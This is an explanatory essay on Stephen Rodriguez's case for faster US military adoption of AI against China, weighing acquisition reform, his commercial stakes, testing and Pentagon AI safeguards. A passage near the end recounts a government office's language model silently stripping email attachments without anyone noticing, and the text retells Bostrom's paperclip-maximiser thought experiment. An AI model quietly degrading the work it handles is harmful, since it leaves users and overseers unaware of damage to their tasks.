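# Stephen Rodriguez on Faster Military Adoption of AI and Competition with China

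## Who Stephen Rodriguez is and where his views are recorded

Stephen Rodriguez is an American investor in defence technology and a senior advisor at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He argues that the United States leads in much of artificial intelligence (AI) technology, but that its armed forces adopt it too slowly to keep ahead of China.

In April 2023, Rodriguez and Clementine Starling, who directed the Atlantic Council's Forward Defense programme, wrote in the trade paper Defense News that the United States has an innovation adoption problem, not an innovation problem. According to a summary on The Runway, an Australian air force website, they blamed long budget cycles and bureaucratic hurdles at the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025). War on the Rocks' *Innovation Adoption for All* (2024) credits the phrase to Eric Schmidt, the former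 chief executive of Google, who used it in 2018. Schmidt was the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department on technology.

Rodriguez's career partly explains why he emphasizes buying technology over inventing it. He started shortly before September 11, 2001 at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works largely for the US government, where he supported the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. New America's *Stephen P. Rodriguez*, a biography from his time as a fellow at the think tank, lists him as lead architect of several wargames, exercises in which officials act out a possible conflict. After working for Robert Gates, who became defence secretary in late 2006, he joined a venture-backed technology company. By his own account, he came to run it and exited in 2010. The company was apparently Sentia Group, an AI firm where his biographies list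 him as a vice president.

He calls what happened next an accident of timing. Chuck Hagel, defence secretary from 2013 to 2015, had begun the Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to use new technology to make up for the growing strength of rival militaries. The Pentagon wanted people who knew both policy and the technology business. Rodriguez helped set up the organisation that became the National Security Innovation Network, a Pentagon office that connects the military with startups and universities. He also founded One Defense, a consulting firm that uses machine learning to find promising commercial software and hardware and bring them into the defence industry faster.

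Rodriguez's complaint about slowness is older than his interest in military AI. *Five New Rules for Defense Innovation* (Rodriguez and Zega, 2015) lists a very low rate of turning research into working equipment among the reasons people feared for the Pentagon's technological edge.

### Adoption and acquisition

Two terms are central to that argument. Adoption means that the armed forces buy, field and use a technology, as distinct from inventing it. A country may be considered a leader in image recognition because one of its companies has an excellent program for spotting vehicles in satellite images, even though no military unit has installed the program. Acquisition is the Pentagon's process for setting requirements for equipment and software, and for funding, buying and testing them. A technology normally has to go through acquisition before it counts as adopted.

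Different people control different steps of the process, and Rodriguez gives startups a rule of thumb for finding them, the "four M's". He explained it in *Nadia Schadlow and Stephen Rodriguez*, an episode of Building the Base, a podcast on the defence industry. A company needs money, from an official who controls a budget or knows where one is, and a mission, which is a written requirement that its product can meet. It also needs motivation, provided by a champion senior enough to press the case, and a mechanism, the contract through which the government can legally pay. He warns newcomers that "the general is not going to save you", since they tend to look for a champion and neglect the other three.

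Congress funds research and development separately from procurement. A startup can therefore win a research contract and build a prototype that soldiers like, then discover that nobody set aside procurement funds to buy it in quantity. People in the field call this gap the "valley of death".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also links adoption to acquisition, as Rodriguez does. It judged that the military cannot solve its adoption problem without overhauling acquisition, and doubted that lawmakers would pass such an overhaul. The Pentagon has now drawn up its own plan for one. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, the plan would abolish the old system for setting requirements and favour commercial products even if the first version does only 85 per cent of the job.

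### His own words and other people's

Rodriguez has published little specifically on AI, and other people wrote much of the AI policy associated with him. The sources differ considerably in how directly they reflect his views.

The fullest direct record is the podcast. Its hosts, Lauren Bedula and Hondo Geurts, recorded the episode in December 2024 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly gathering of officials, officers and defence executives in California, and published it in January 2025. It lasts about half an hour and also features Nadia Schadlow, the architect of the 2017 US National Security Strategy. Some of the more quotable remarks on AI are hers. She worried about what AI means for humanity and proposed using it to find redundant regulations. Rodriguez answered her worry with a few sentences on whether society should speed technology up or slow it down, which are the closest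 thing to a statement of his own on the risks of AI. He was speaking unscripted in a friendly conversation, so those sentences should not be read as a carefully worded position.

His longest text on the subject is *A Candle in the Dark* (Nurkin and Rodriguez, 2019), which proposes a national security strategy for AI and has sections on ethics and safety. Tate Nurkin is a defence analyst and a fellow at the Atlantic Council. A notice at the front of the paper makes the two men "solely responsible for its analysis and recommendations", so Rodriguez is answerable for its contents, although outsiders can't tell which of them drafted a given sentence. A larger drawback is that the paper came out three years before ChatGPT, and Rodriguez may have changed his mind on some of it.

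The reports of the two Atlantic Council commissions he directed are better known than either, but he wrote none of them. The first commission dealt with defence innovation adoption. Its interim report, *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption interim report*, by Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani (2023), lists Rodriguez as commission director. The final report, *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption*, by McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues (2024), has four authors. The second commission dealt with software-defined warfare, the idea that military advantage comes increasingly from software that engineers can update quickly, on both old and new platforms. McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin wrote its report, published in March 2025. According to the Atlantic Council, they presented the recommendations at the launch, while Rodriguez moderated a different panel.

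As the second commission's director, Rodriguez presumably agrees with the general direction of its report, though not necessarily with every paragraph. On the podcast he says "we" when discussing the commission's work and explains its main points with evident pride, and in a later article he says he campaigned for the idea for eighteen months. But three other people drafted the text, for a panel of commissioners whose chairs included a former defence secretary.

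Rodriguez's own remarks and the articles he signed alone give his view, and joint work gives a view he shares with his co-author. A commission report gives the commission's position and is evidence of his own only on points he has repeated in his own name.

The rule applies to the claim at the head of this section. The Atlantic Council's *Software-defined warfare*, a notice for the second commission's report, puts the claim most clearly, saying that America leads in commercial technology such as AI but its military institutions "are not built to adopt these innovations quickly". Rodriguez himself made the point about slow adoption in 2023, with Starling. The best support for the American lead in AI is the conclusion of the 2019 paper, where he and Nurkin wrote more cautiously that the United States "still holds advantages".

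### What he writes about now

In recent years Rodriguez has focused far more on industry and investment than on AI safety. His author page at the online magazine *War on the Rocks* lists the fifteen latest items he wrote or took part in, going back to March 2015, and none has AI in its title. Even at the AI+Expo conference in June 2025, he sat on a panel about government procurement.

In July 2025 Rodriguez published *Titans, Trailblazers, and Translators* with Austin Gray, co-founder of a company that builds autonomous vessels. Gray and Rodriguez (2025) object to treating the old weapons manufacturers and the new software firms as rivals. The "titans", such as Lockheed Martin, have factories and experience with secret programmes. The "trailblazers", such as Anduril and Palantir, write software quickly but cannot produce a warship with software alone. The "translators", such as Booz Allen,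 fit the trailblazers' products to the titans' platforms. Gray and Rodriguez want the Pentagon to insist on open designs, so that software from several suppliers can compete for a place on the same ship or aircraft, and to reward programme managers for speed and successful integration. They consider this urgent because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which makes civilian technology and research available to its armed forces. The article discusses AI mainly as something that firms like Booz Allen help the military to absorb. It does not discuss how to test an AI system or who is responsible for its mistakes.

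In September 2026, Rodriguez (2026) published *Washington's Foreign Equity Bets Need Better Governance*, which discusses the US government's use of loans and shareholdings to support foreign producers of critical minerals. One of them, a Brazilian rare-earths company, received a loan commitment of $565 million while it was still privately held. Rodriguez wants the government to demand four things before it takes a stake in an unlisted foreign company: a board with a majority independent of management, an independent audit committee, audited accounts, and a right of consent if the company stops complying. He leaves out rules on executive pay, which he thinks add cost without protecting the taxpayer. He argues that a short standard list would let the agencies move efficiently and defend their decisions afterwards. He presents these safeguards as a help to speed, but his argument concerns corporate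 governance and does not automatically apply to weapons software.

### The financial interest

Rodriguez stands to gain from the faster military adoption of AI that he recommends. His current Atlantic Council biography, *Stephen Rodriguez*, puts him on the boards of fourteen venture-backed companies, including Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles; Firestorm, which makes drones; and Smack Technologies, which develops AI for military planning. In 2019 the number was eight. The current figure may slightly overstate his formal power, since *Stephen Rodriguez*, his page at DCVC, the venture capital firm where he is an operating partner, describes him as "board member, advisor, or observer" to more than a dozen companies, and observers usually have no vote. He also chairs Booz Allen's Defense Technology Board and Blue Forge Alliance, an organisation with ties to naval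 shipbuilding.

Rodriguez is open about his commercial interests. On the podcast he remarked that he sits on too many defence technology boards. He also called himself "self interested", but only when recalling how he had urged well-known venture capitalists to invest in defence in 2014 and 2015 and they had refused. He and Gray are more direct in the 2025 article, where they acknowledge "a commercial interest" in favourable conditions for their own companies.

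The same article also shows the interest most clearly. It calls Booz Allen "the crucial connective tissue" of the defence industry, regrets that the government is cutting the kind of contracts the firm depends on, and predicts, without comparing cost or quality, that citizens will be worse off if civil servants take over the work. The article appeared in *Cogs of War*, a section that War on the Rocks runs in partnership with Booz Allen, and Rodriguez's biography in the 2019 paper lists War on the Rocks among the companies he served as a director or adviser. His view on using contractors rather than government staff should therefore count for little until someone without a stake supports it.

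A financial interest is a reason to check an argument, but it does not make the argument wrong. It also casts less doubt on the broader claim. Anyone can examine how far American companies lead in AI, how long the Pentagon takes to buy software, and what the Chinese military is doing with AI, and the answers do not depend on who owns shares in which companies.

His commercial interest may still bias his argument in ways that are hard for him to notice. Someone who sells to the Pentagon feels the cost of every delay but seldom hears about the failures that delays prevent, so he will probably have more to report about paperwork than about trials that caught a fault. The Pentagon's slow adoption of software also doesn't by itself show that it should buy more from private vendors, since it could instead hire more programmers of its own.

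Rodriguez is a venture investor with ties to both startups and established defense contractors, so the usual suspicion that such an investor wants to move money from the old contractors to startups fits him badly. In a February 2024 remark reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Rodriguez in War on the Rocks on Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2024), he said that the first commission had set out to do more than demand money for startups, and had tried to help new and established firms alike. Both kinds of firm do better when the Pentagon buys more and buys sooner.

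## The case for urgency: China and the slow path from technology to use

Put together from his writings, the podcast and the commissions' work, Rodriguez's case for faster adoption has four premises:

1. China is a serious competitor, and its government steers AI towards military use.
2. As the basic techniques of AI spread, the advantage passes to whoever applies them first.
3. Acquisition, more than technology, holds the United States back.
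4. There is little time left.

He concludes that the Pentagon should change how it buys, so that commercial software reaches the forces within a year or two.

### China as a directed competitor

Nurkin and Rodriguez begin with the three-stage plan China published in July 2017 for leading the world in AI by 2030, which set targets for research, the size of the industry and the training of specialists. The Chinese military gets the results through military-civil fusion and wants to use them for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war in which AI and autonomous systems are central. Nurkin and Rodriguez thought this shift could let China stop trying to catch up with the American defence industry and take the lead in a new kind of fighting.

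They compared the two countries' strengths as follows:

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Research and applications | AI science and core concepts | Turning core concepts into new applications, especially in commercial information and communications technology |
| Enabling technologies | Semiconductors | 5G networks and quantum computing |
| Domestic industry | The world's leading high-tech industry, though the government has struggled to enlist it for national security | Moving commercial technology to the military through government direction, pressure and military-civil fusion |

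Nurkin and Rodriguez offered this as a simplified picture, and some of the surrounding argument is out of date. They complained that the United States, unlike China, had no national AI strategy. Jake Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Washington now has an AI Action Plan that calls for aggressive military adoption, and that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force.

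Their most striking evidence of Chinese skill was a test in June 2017, when a state-owned electronics company flew a swarm of 119 drones, then the largest military test of its kind. The following May, another company sent out 56 unmanned boats, which formed the outline of China's first aircraft carrier. Both events showed that Chinese engineers could coordinate many machines in a planned display. Finding and attacking targets while an enemy jams the radio links is much harder. Even in Ukraine, where both sides have strong reasons to master swarming, it remains immature, and every swarm still needs at least one pilot. In January 2026, the head of a Ukrainian drone-guidance company called the state of swarming "overstated".

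Nurkin and Rodriguez also worried about data, which developers need to train AI systems. They cited a forecast by IDC, a market research firm, that by 2025 China would hold 28 per cent of the world's data and the United States 18 per cent, almost the reverse of their shares in 2010. Based on IDC's estimate of the world total, China would have about 49 zettabytes and the United States 32 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Even if the forecast was exactly right, national totals are a poor measure of military strength. Nurkin and Rodriguez conceded that financial records would not improve a drone swarm, but they expected voice, face and biometric data to help with some military and security uses.

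American forces mostly lack usable data of their own, and more data from American consumers would not fix this. McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025), in *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*, extrapolated from older figures that the US military would generate about 352 terabytes a day in 2025, sixteen times as much as in 2017. They found that the Pentagon still did not follow its own plan for organising and sharing that data. An Army project manager quoted by Steckler said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled.

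In February 2020, a few months after the paper, Rodriguez gave a reason to doubt that China was ahead in applying AI. He told the Wall Street Journal that China "does lag when it comes to commercial enterprise adoption of AI technologies", except in consumer uses such as facial recognition in shops, according to the Atlantic Council's *Stephen Rodriguez in The Wall Street Journal* (2020). He was agreeing with a report by the research firm Cognilytica, which, the Atlantic Council noted, scored the United States, France and Israel above China on corporate adoption. His comments seem at odds with the 2019 paper, which had cited a consultancy's finding that 85 per cent of Chinese companies were "players" in AI.

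A 2024 survey of companies found a similar pattern with generative AI. NBC Connecticut's *China is leading on GenAI experimentation, but lags U.S. in implementation* reports that 64 per cent of the Chinese companies surveyed were running early experiments but had not fully built the technology into their business. AI changes quickly, so a two-year-old survey is weak evidence about Chinese companies today.

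The lag matters to the military argument because an army, like a large, old company, has to fit new software into supply, maintenance and planning systems that different people built at different times. The Chinese military probably finds this difficult too. Nurkin and Rodriguez mention that parts of it protect their own research and purchasing programmes, known as "iron rice bowls". They also warn that alarmism about Chinese leadership in AI is "nearly as counterproductive as dismissiveness".

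The more recent evidence is strongest on manufacturing. Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the American commercial market and over 80 per cent of the world market. American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and China is on course to control the market for the older types of chips that drones use in large numbers. China's military is also reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

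China could therefore probably build cheap autonomous systems in quantities the United States can't currently match, but how well its units would use them is much less certain. The Chinese military has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat record with AI to compare with Ukraine's or America's. Rodriguez has good reason to call China a serious and directed competitor, but that does not mean its forces have already adopted AI faster.

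### Does the advantage go to the first to apply AI?

Nurkin and Rodriguez expected America's lead in core technology to matter less as the techniques spread and competition shifted to applications. They relied partly on Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who rated Chinese companies well above American ones for speed, execution and access to data. Lee ran a venture capital firm that invested in Chinese technology, so he had a financial interest in that view.

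Academic work gives better support. Steckler draws on Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who argues that the speed of adoption depends on both money and how far an organisation can change. Steckler also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that states gain a transformative military advantage by spreading a technology through their forces, and that inventing it is not enough.

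American weapons had used automatic target recognition and similar techniques for decades before Ukraine made them cheap and fitted them to drones in large numbers. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for about $300 per drone. A think-tank report that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

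It is less clear that being first matters so much, because if techniques spread, applications do too. The American company SpektreWorks copied Iran's Shahed attack drone, and the copy was flying in combat less than a year after the company won its contract. Russia gained an early advantage with drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which radio signals can't jam. Ukrainian leaders doubted the idea at first but adopted it when frontline soldiers demanded it. In both cases the lead was short. Over a long war, an armed force that can revise its equipment every few weeks is likely to do better than one that merely adopted something first. This is a stronger argument for software-defined warfare than the argument about a race to apply AI.

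Some core technology has also spread less than Nurkin and Rodriguez expected. The United States and its allies still dominate the market for advanced AI chips, although Russia obtains some through smugglers and middlemen.

Faster use does not necessarily win wars either. Maven, an American system that helps analysts find targets, raised the number the military could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, according to an official cited by Steckler. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but Steckler judges that this speed did not bring strategic success.

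### The officer who wants to buy commercial software

Rodriguez illustrated the acquisition problem on Building the Base with the example of an officer who runs a military programme and finds a commercial product that meets the written requirement. US law already directs the Pentagon to prefer commercial products, but Rodriguez said the officer has to complete "a mountain of paperwork" to justify the purchase. Ordering from an established defence contractor is easier, so many officers do that instead.

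Rodriguez said the earlier innovation commission had convinced him that many of the problems people blame on the Pentagon's "culture" are problems of incentives. The people who blame culture, he said, often also insist that the Pentagon has the best men and women in uniform. The same officer would make the commercial purchase if it took less work than the alternative.

The innovation commission's final report, which the Atlantic Council published in January 2024, had urged the Pentagon to adopt private-sector technology faster. The software commission turned that general aim into a narrower programme with three "lines of effort", as Rodriguez described them:

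- **Improving old equipment with new software.** He compared this to an iPhone or a Tesla, which can gain new functions or better battery life while the hardware stays the same.
- **Building new systems around software from the start.** His example was Titan, a Palantir project for the military.
- **Improving the Pentagon's everyday software.** He mentioned its notoriously tedious travel system, on the grounds that soldiers who spend less time booking trips have more time to prepare for war.

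McNamara and colleagues made nine recommendations, and the one on buying would reverse the burden in Rodriguez's example by requiring officials to get extra justification and approval to commission custom software. Suppliers could appeal against a decision that no commercial product was suitable. An officer buying commercial software might still have a lot of paperwork, however. The same recommendations would have programme managers record how they searched for commercial products and compare the full cost and time of buying with those of building, and officials who write requirements would have to add a written justification.

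Companies would gain from a rule that favours commercial software, and the commission's industry members included the chief executives of Lockheed Martin and Primer AI. The three authors took sole responsibility for the recommendations. Even so, the Pentagon would be wise to use its own past projects to test the claim that buying software is cheaper than building it.

The funding proposal concerns the separate funds that Congress provides for research, for procurement, and for operations and maintenance. This division suits a tank, which engineers design, factories build and mechanics then repair. Software does not go through those stages in order, since a single update may fix a fault, add a function and replace a licensed component. Officials can spend months or years arguing over which fund may pay for an update, and a command in the field that wants an upgrade has only operations money.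 McNamara and colleagues would let officials spend any money appropriated for a piece of software on any work on it.

McNamara and colleagues also proposed training for senior leaders, six-month placements for officers in software companies, and a group of 50 to 100 experienced software engineers to advise programme offices on what to buy and how to fit it together. They state that the aim is not to help the Pentagon write more of its own software, so they do not pursue a larger in-house workforce.

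Officials have since carried out some of this programme. McNamara and colleagues wanted to exempt most software from the Pentagon's old procedure for setting requirements, which the Pentagon has now abolished. It has also given new portfolio executives control over entire groups of related equipment, and Congress has put parts of two procurement reform bills into the defence act for 2026. Steckler, who describes these changes, does not mention the flexible software money or the group of engineers. He finds the military's efforts to recruit technical talent too small and too concentrated at senior levels. The Pentagon lost about 8 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025.

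One of the reforms, abolishing the requirements procedure, removed a delay but may also make it harder for companies to tell what the military wants them to build. Past experience is discouraging too. Steckler quotes an official history of acquisition reform from 1960 to 2009 that is subtitled "An Elusive Goal".

### Barriers that purchasing reform would leave in place

Steckler's study is the best test of Rodriguez's diagnosis. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, drew on his own experience and on interviews. He sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, fitting new systems into units, and human oversight. Purchasing rules fall mainly under bureaucracy.

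A case from Steckler's own service shows how adoption can fail after the military has bought the equipment. In Iraq in 2006 the Army paired drones with Apache helicopters, and a commander reported that mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still continued until 2025, partly because it promoted people who persisted and reported success. In 2021 it named his squadron its top aviation battalion, in part for its commitment to the scheme.

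This case partly supports Rodriguez, since the "culture" that kept the Shadow flying looks like a set of incentives. But those incentives concerned promotion and honest reporting. Easier purchasing would not have changed them, and it might even have helped the Army buy more of the wrong drone.

Some obstacles are political and have nothing to do with the purchasing rules. For more than a decade the Air Force has tried to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on something better suited to electronic warfare, but congressional committees have repeatedly refused.

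The industrial barrier may be the hardest to remove. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy, which fits Rodriguez's account, but Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing. Austin Gray, Rodriguez's co-author on the 2025 article, told Steckler that builders of unmanned ships compete with AI data centres for engines.

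Rodriguez's own examples of American weakness support the same conclusion, because they are shortages of ammunition. On the podcast he said that the United States had used up ten years of stockpiles within a month or two in Ukraine, and had run out of Tomahawk cruise missiles after a week of bombing the Houthis in Yemen. He was giving rough figures in conversation. Better software might help the forces waste fewer missiles, but factories still have to make them.

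Rodriguez could reasonably reply that Steckler chose autonomous drones because they are among the hardest cases, and that Steckler accepts that software-only tools are easier to build and spread. Much of Rodriguez's programme consists of such tools, and purchasing reform should help them most. Even then, someone has to persuade people to use them. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Training and evidence that the update worked would have helped more than a quicker contract.

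### How short is the time?

On the podcast, Rodriguez dismissed the idea of a commission on the military of 2032 as "way too late", joking that by then "we're all going to be dead or speaking Chinese". He was explaining a political choice. Officials and companies think about the short term, so the commission instead looked for improvements that the Pentagon could make within a year or two. He didn't estimate when a war might start or how likely it was, and the joke is not evidence that one is close. The United States and China have not gone to war in the two years since, though that doesn't prove the danger was imaginary.

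McNamara and colleagues give a more sober reason to hurry. If a war breaks out this decade, American forces will fight it mostly with the equipment they already have, and new software is one of the few ways to improve that equipment in time. This argument doesn't depend on predicting when a war would start.

The 2026 National Defense Strategy moved deterring China down to second priority, behind defending the homeland and the Western Hemisphere, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College. The article nevertheless maintains that American acquisition is too slow to match China's pace of adaptation.

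The best evidence for urgency is how slowly the military changes. The Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the final version in June 2025. In May 2023 the United States agreed to the transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine, which was already fighting for its survival, and the first aircraft arrived fifteen months later. Steckler expects a major war to remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles, but the military would still need components that American industry can't yet make, as well as new training and supply systems. He concludes that it may be too late to start work on these once the war begins.

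That is a good argument for acting now, but it also counts against Rodriguez's dismissal of 2032. A software upgrade may take months, while a domestic supply of batteries, motors and rare earths will take years. The Pentagon needs to plan for both, and a commission on the military of 2032 could still influence the supply effort.

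## Speed, caution and safeguards in his account

If American forces must fight with the equipment they have, new software should reach them quickly, but faulty updates will then reach them quickly too. Rodriguez has discussed that danger at length only in the 2019 paper, where he and Nurkin called for "a more risk-tolerant approach" to bringing AI into national security and for more research on making AI safe.

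They seem to have used "risk" mainly to mean the chance of spending money on technology that disappoints. They expected acquisition officials and congressional committees to be wary of AI that wasn't fully proven, and treated this wariness as an obstacle. But in one of their own examples, more caution at the start might have saved much of the money. The Army spent more than $19 billion on the Future Combat System, a family of networked vehicles and aircraft, before Robert Gates decided in 2009 that it would never be ready.

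### The safety proposals of 2019

Nurkin and Rodriguez held that AI is neither good nor bad in itself, and that any judgement on it must consider who uses it, how, and for what purpose. A concert organiser can use AI to spot a stalker of Taylor Swift in the crowd, while the Chinese government uses it to repress the Uighurs. Nurkin and Rodriguez therefore preferred rules for particular uses over rules for whole technologies.

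The weakest part of this test is the "who". A government that believes in its own good intentions will tend to excuse itself, and Nurkin and Rodriguez quoted an American general who called the United States "the good guys". Their argument about institutions was better. San Francisco had banned its police from using facial recognition, and they thought that police programmes in Chicago and New Orleans that used AI to predict crime deserved review. Good intentions also don't stop a program from mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher. Nurkin and Rodriguez treated such mistakes as a question of safety, by which they meant that a system does what its users intend.

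They made four main proposals:

- **Research.** The government would spend more on AI safety and ethics, especially for military uses. Some of the money would go to "explainable AI", a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help people understand why a system reached its conclusion.
- **National standards.** The United States would set standards for safe and ethical AI and try to turn them into global norms with other countries.
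- **Accountability.** The law would hold people responsible for irresponsible uses of AI.
- **A limited international agreement.** Governments would regulate some military uses of AI without necessarily banning them.

Their model for the agreement was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which governments signed when space technology was about as young as AI was in 2019. Nurkin and Rodriguez credited it with preventing the weaponization of space for fifty years, but the treaty is narrower than they suggested, because it bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional weapons. An agreement on AI would also be harder to verify, since a rocket launch is visible from far away, while a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical. Still, the proposal shows that in 2019 Rodriguez did not want to speed up every use of AI. He and Nurkin listed lethal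 autonomous weapons among the applications that international norms might help to slow.

### When a safeguard costs time

Nurkin and Rodriguez also wrote that leading the world in AI ethics and safety would help the United States compete with China. The claim has some merit. Google chose not to renew its Maven contract after many of its engineers objected, so a military that engineers trust can expect more help from them. Corrupted data also makes a weapon less effective, so a trial that catches it makes the force both stronger and safer.

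Safety stops being a competitive advantage when a safeguard takes time and brings no military gain. Suppose a three-month trial would show that a targeting program occasionally confuses farm vehicles with rocket launchers. Without the trial, the army would waste some ammunition and kill some farmers, but it might not lose a battle. An officer who valued safety only as a competitive advantage would field the program now and fix it later. He would need another reason to insist on the trial, such as the law of war or the wrongness of killing bystanders.

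Nurkin and Rodriguez also wrote that ethics should constrain the United States, although they expected its rivals to accept few such limits. They didn't say how much delay a safeguard may cause before it stifles useful technology.

The harm from a three-month delay probably depends on when it comes. In peacetime it does little harm, because nobody is relying on the program in battle. But a ship under missile attack may be better off with a half-tested update than with none. The slow trials should therefore happen before a war, and anyone who thinks a war may be close has a reason to start them early.

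### "Develop the technology before we know"

On Building the Base, Schadlow asked whether Rodriguez shared her worry about what AI means for humanity. He didn't quite answer, saying the subject was a little outside the commission's remit. He then said society has to choose where to stand between accelerating and decelerating technology in general. He thought people got caught up in minor policy debates and overlooked this choice.

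He then paraphrased Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, who had spoken at the forum that morning. Karp had hinted that he might favour slowing the technology down if people understood it better, but that for now nobody knows what they are getting into. Rodriguez compared this to the politicians' line about having to pass a bill to find out what is in it. He said society must "develop the technology before we know what we should be scared of". It isn't entirely clear where Karp's opinion ends and Rodriguez's begins, but Rodriguez gave no sign of disagreeing. Schadlow replied that slowing down was impossible anyway. Her argument, unlike his, would hold even if everyone knew the dangers in advance.

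Engineers discover some problems only by building. At Hudson Institute's June 2026 panel *Winning the Innovation Competition*, Shawn Venditti of Lockheed Martin recalled a DARPA project on countering adaptive radars. For about two years the team treated it as an algorithm problem. Then they realised they also needed a way to tell what happened to their system when an enemy disrupted it.

Other dangers are clear much earlier, and some can be described before the machine exists. Nurkin and Rodriguez had themselves listed biased data, deliberately corrupted data and inputs designed to fool an algorithm. They had also retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, in which a superintelligent machine destroys the world to make more paper clips.

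The comparison with a bill also fails, because passing a bill puts it into force, which is closer to fielding a weapon than to developing one. A laboratory can build a targeting program, run it on recorded video, try it on a test range and then abandon it. The remark supports building things to find out what they do, but not fielding them before anyone knows. Testing first is even more important when people don't yet know what to fear.

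In practice, development and fielding are harder to separate. A finished prototype attracts money and supporters, and a rival government may copy it. Rodriguez also wants to shorten the time between a working prototype and its use by soldiers, but much of the learning he describes would have to happen during that time.

His single scale from acceleration to deceleration is also hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper. If the ethics of AI depends on its use, a government can speed up software for aircraft maintenance and slow down autonomous weapons at the same time.

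### Paperwork and tests

In Rodriguez's example, an officer faced a mountain of paperwork to justify buying a commercial product. Abolishing that paperwork would not shorten any safety trial. A trial can reveal something nobody knew, such as that a drone loses its target in rain, and the result can stop the purchase. One way to judge a step that causes delay is to ask what officials learn from it and whether that could change their decision.

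Some rules are hard to sort this way. At the Hudson panel, Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of wireless technology companies, described a government office that had installed a language model to comply with cybersecurity rules. The model stripped the attachments from emails the office sent him, and the office didn't notice. He also described military units that strap a Starlink satellite terminal to a vehicle to get a job done and alarm everyone by bypassing the cybersecurity rules. The email filter was a bad check. The rules on terminals may be slow, but an unapproved terminal could give away a vehicle's position or let an enemy into the network.

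The same problem arises with counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wants to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding them. Some of these approvals are presumably clerical, but others may protect nearby aircraft and radio users, so whether the reform is wise depends on which steps he removes.

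McNamara and colleagues accepted that officials must test AI-enabled systems before fielding them, but found that the Pentagon could not do this quickly or thoroughly enough. Its live test ranges are decades old and were designed for other kinds of equipment, and worries about secrecy keep many teams from experimenting freely there. The Pentagon also lacks data from live tests and good tools for analysing it.

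McNamara and colleagues wanted the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test facilities, to build simulations that its innovation offices could use. In their example, an office testing drone swarms in these simulations might discover hostile code hidden in a commercial component. Testers would also keep collecting data after a system is fielded, since an update can introduce a new fault.

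More testing capacity reduces the time AI systems wait to be tested without dropping the requirement to test them. This is the best answer to the conflict between speed and caution in any work connected with Rodriguez. But simulations can miss problems their designers didn't anticipate, so the Pentagon would still need live trials.

A second proposal is weaker. McNamara and colleagues suggested that mature vendors with their own advanced test facilities could certify their own products, using measures they had helped the centre develop. This would save time, but it would let a company grade a product it wants to sell. In his 2026 article on foreign mining companies, Rodriguez insisted on independent audit committees and audited accounts, and the case for outside checks is at least as strong for weapons.

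Defense Writers Group's *The Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (2025) lists Rodriguez among the speakers at a press briefing the day before the report came out, but he does not appear to have commented on testing himself.

### The Pentagon's safeguards in 2026

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after Nurkin and Rodriguez had published their paper. They require people to take responsibility for AI systems, limit unintended bias, understand how the systems work, test them for defined uses, and be able to switch them off. Mark Esper, then defence secretary, later co-chaired the software commission. The principles are only policy, so a future secretary could drop them. A U.S. Senate bill from June 2026 would write them into law, including operators' ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways.

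The main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, who wrote the foreword to the 2019 paper, signed the first version in 2012. Nurkin and Rodriguez wrote that the directive requires every weapon to have a human "in or on the loop". A person in the loop chooses the targets, while a person on the loop supervises the weapon and can intervene.

The directive is looser than that. According to the Department of War's summary of the 2023 version, a weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For some weapons, that could mean a person chooses where and when to release them but doesn't approve each target. Nurkin and Rodriguez added that weapons outside both categories go to a senior-level review, so "every" was too strong even by their own account. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

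It relies on procedure instead. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and that operators must learn the system's limits in realistic conditions. The first review partly answers Rodriguez's remark on the podcast, because it makes officials consider what might go wrong before development formally begins.

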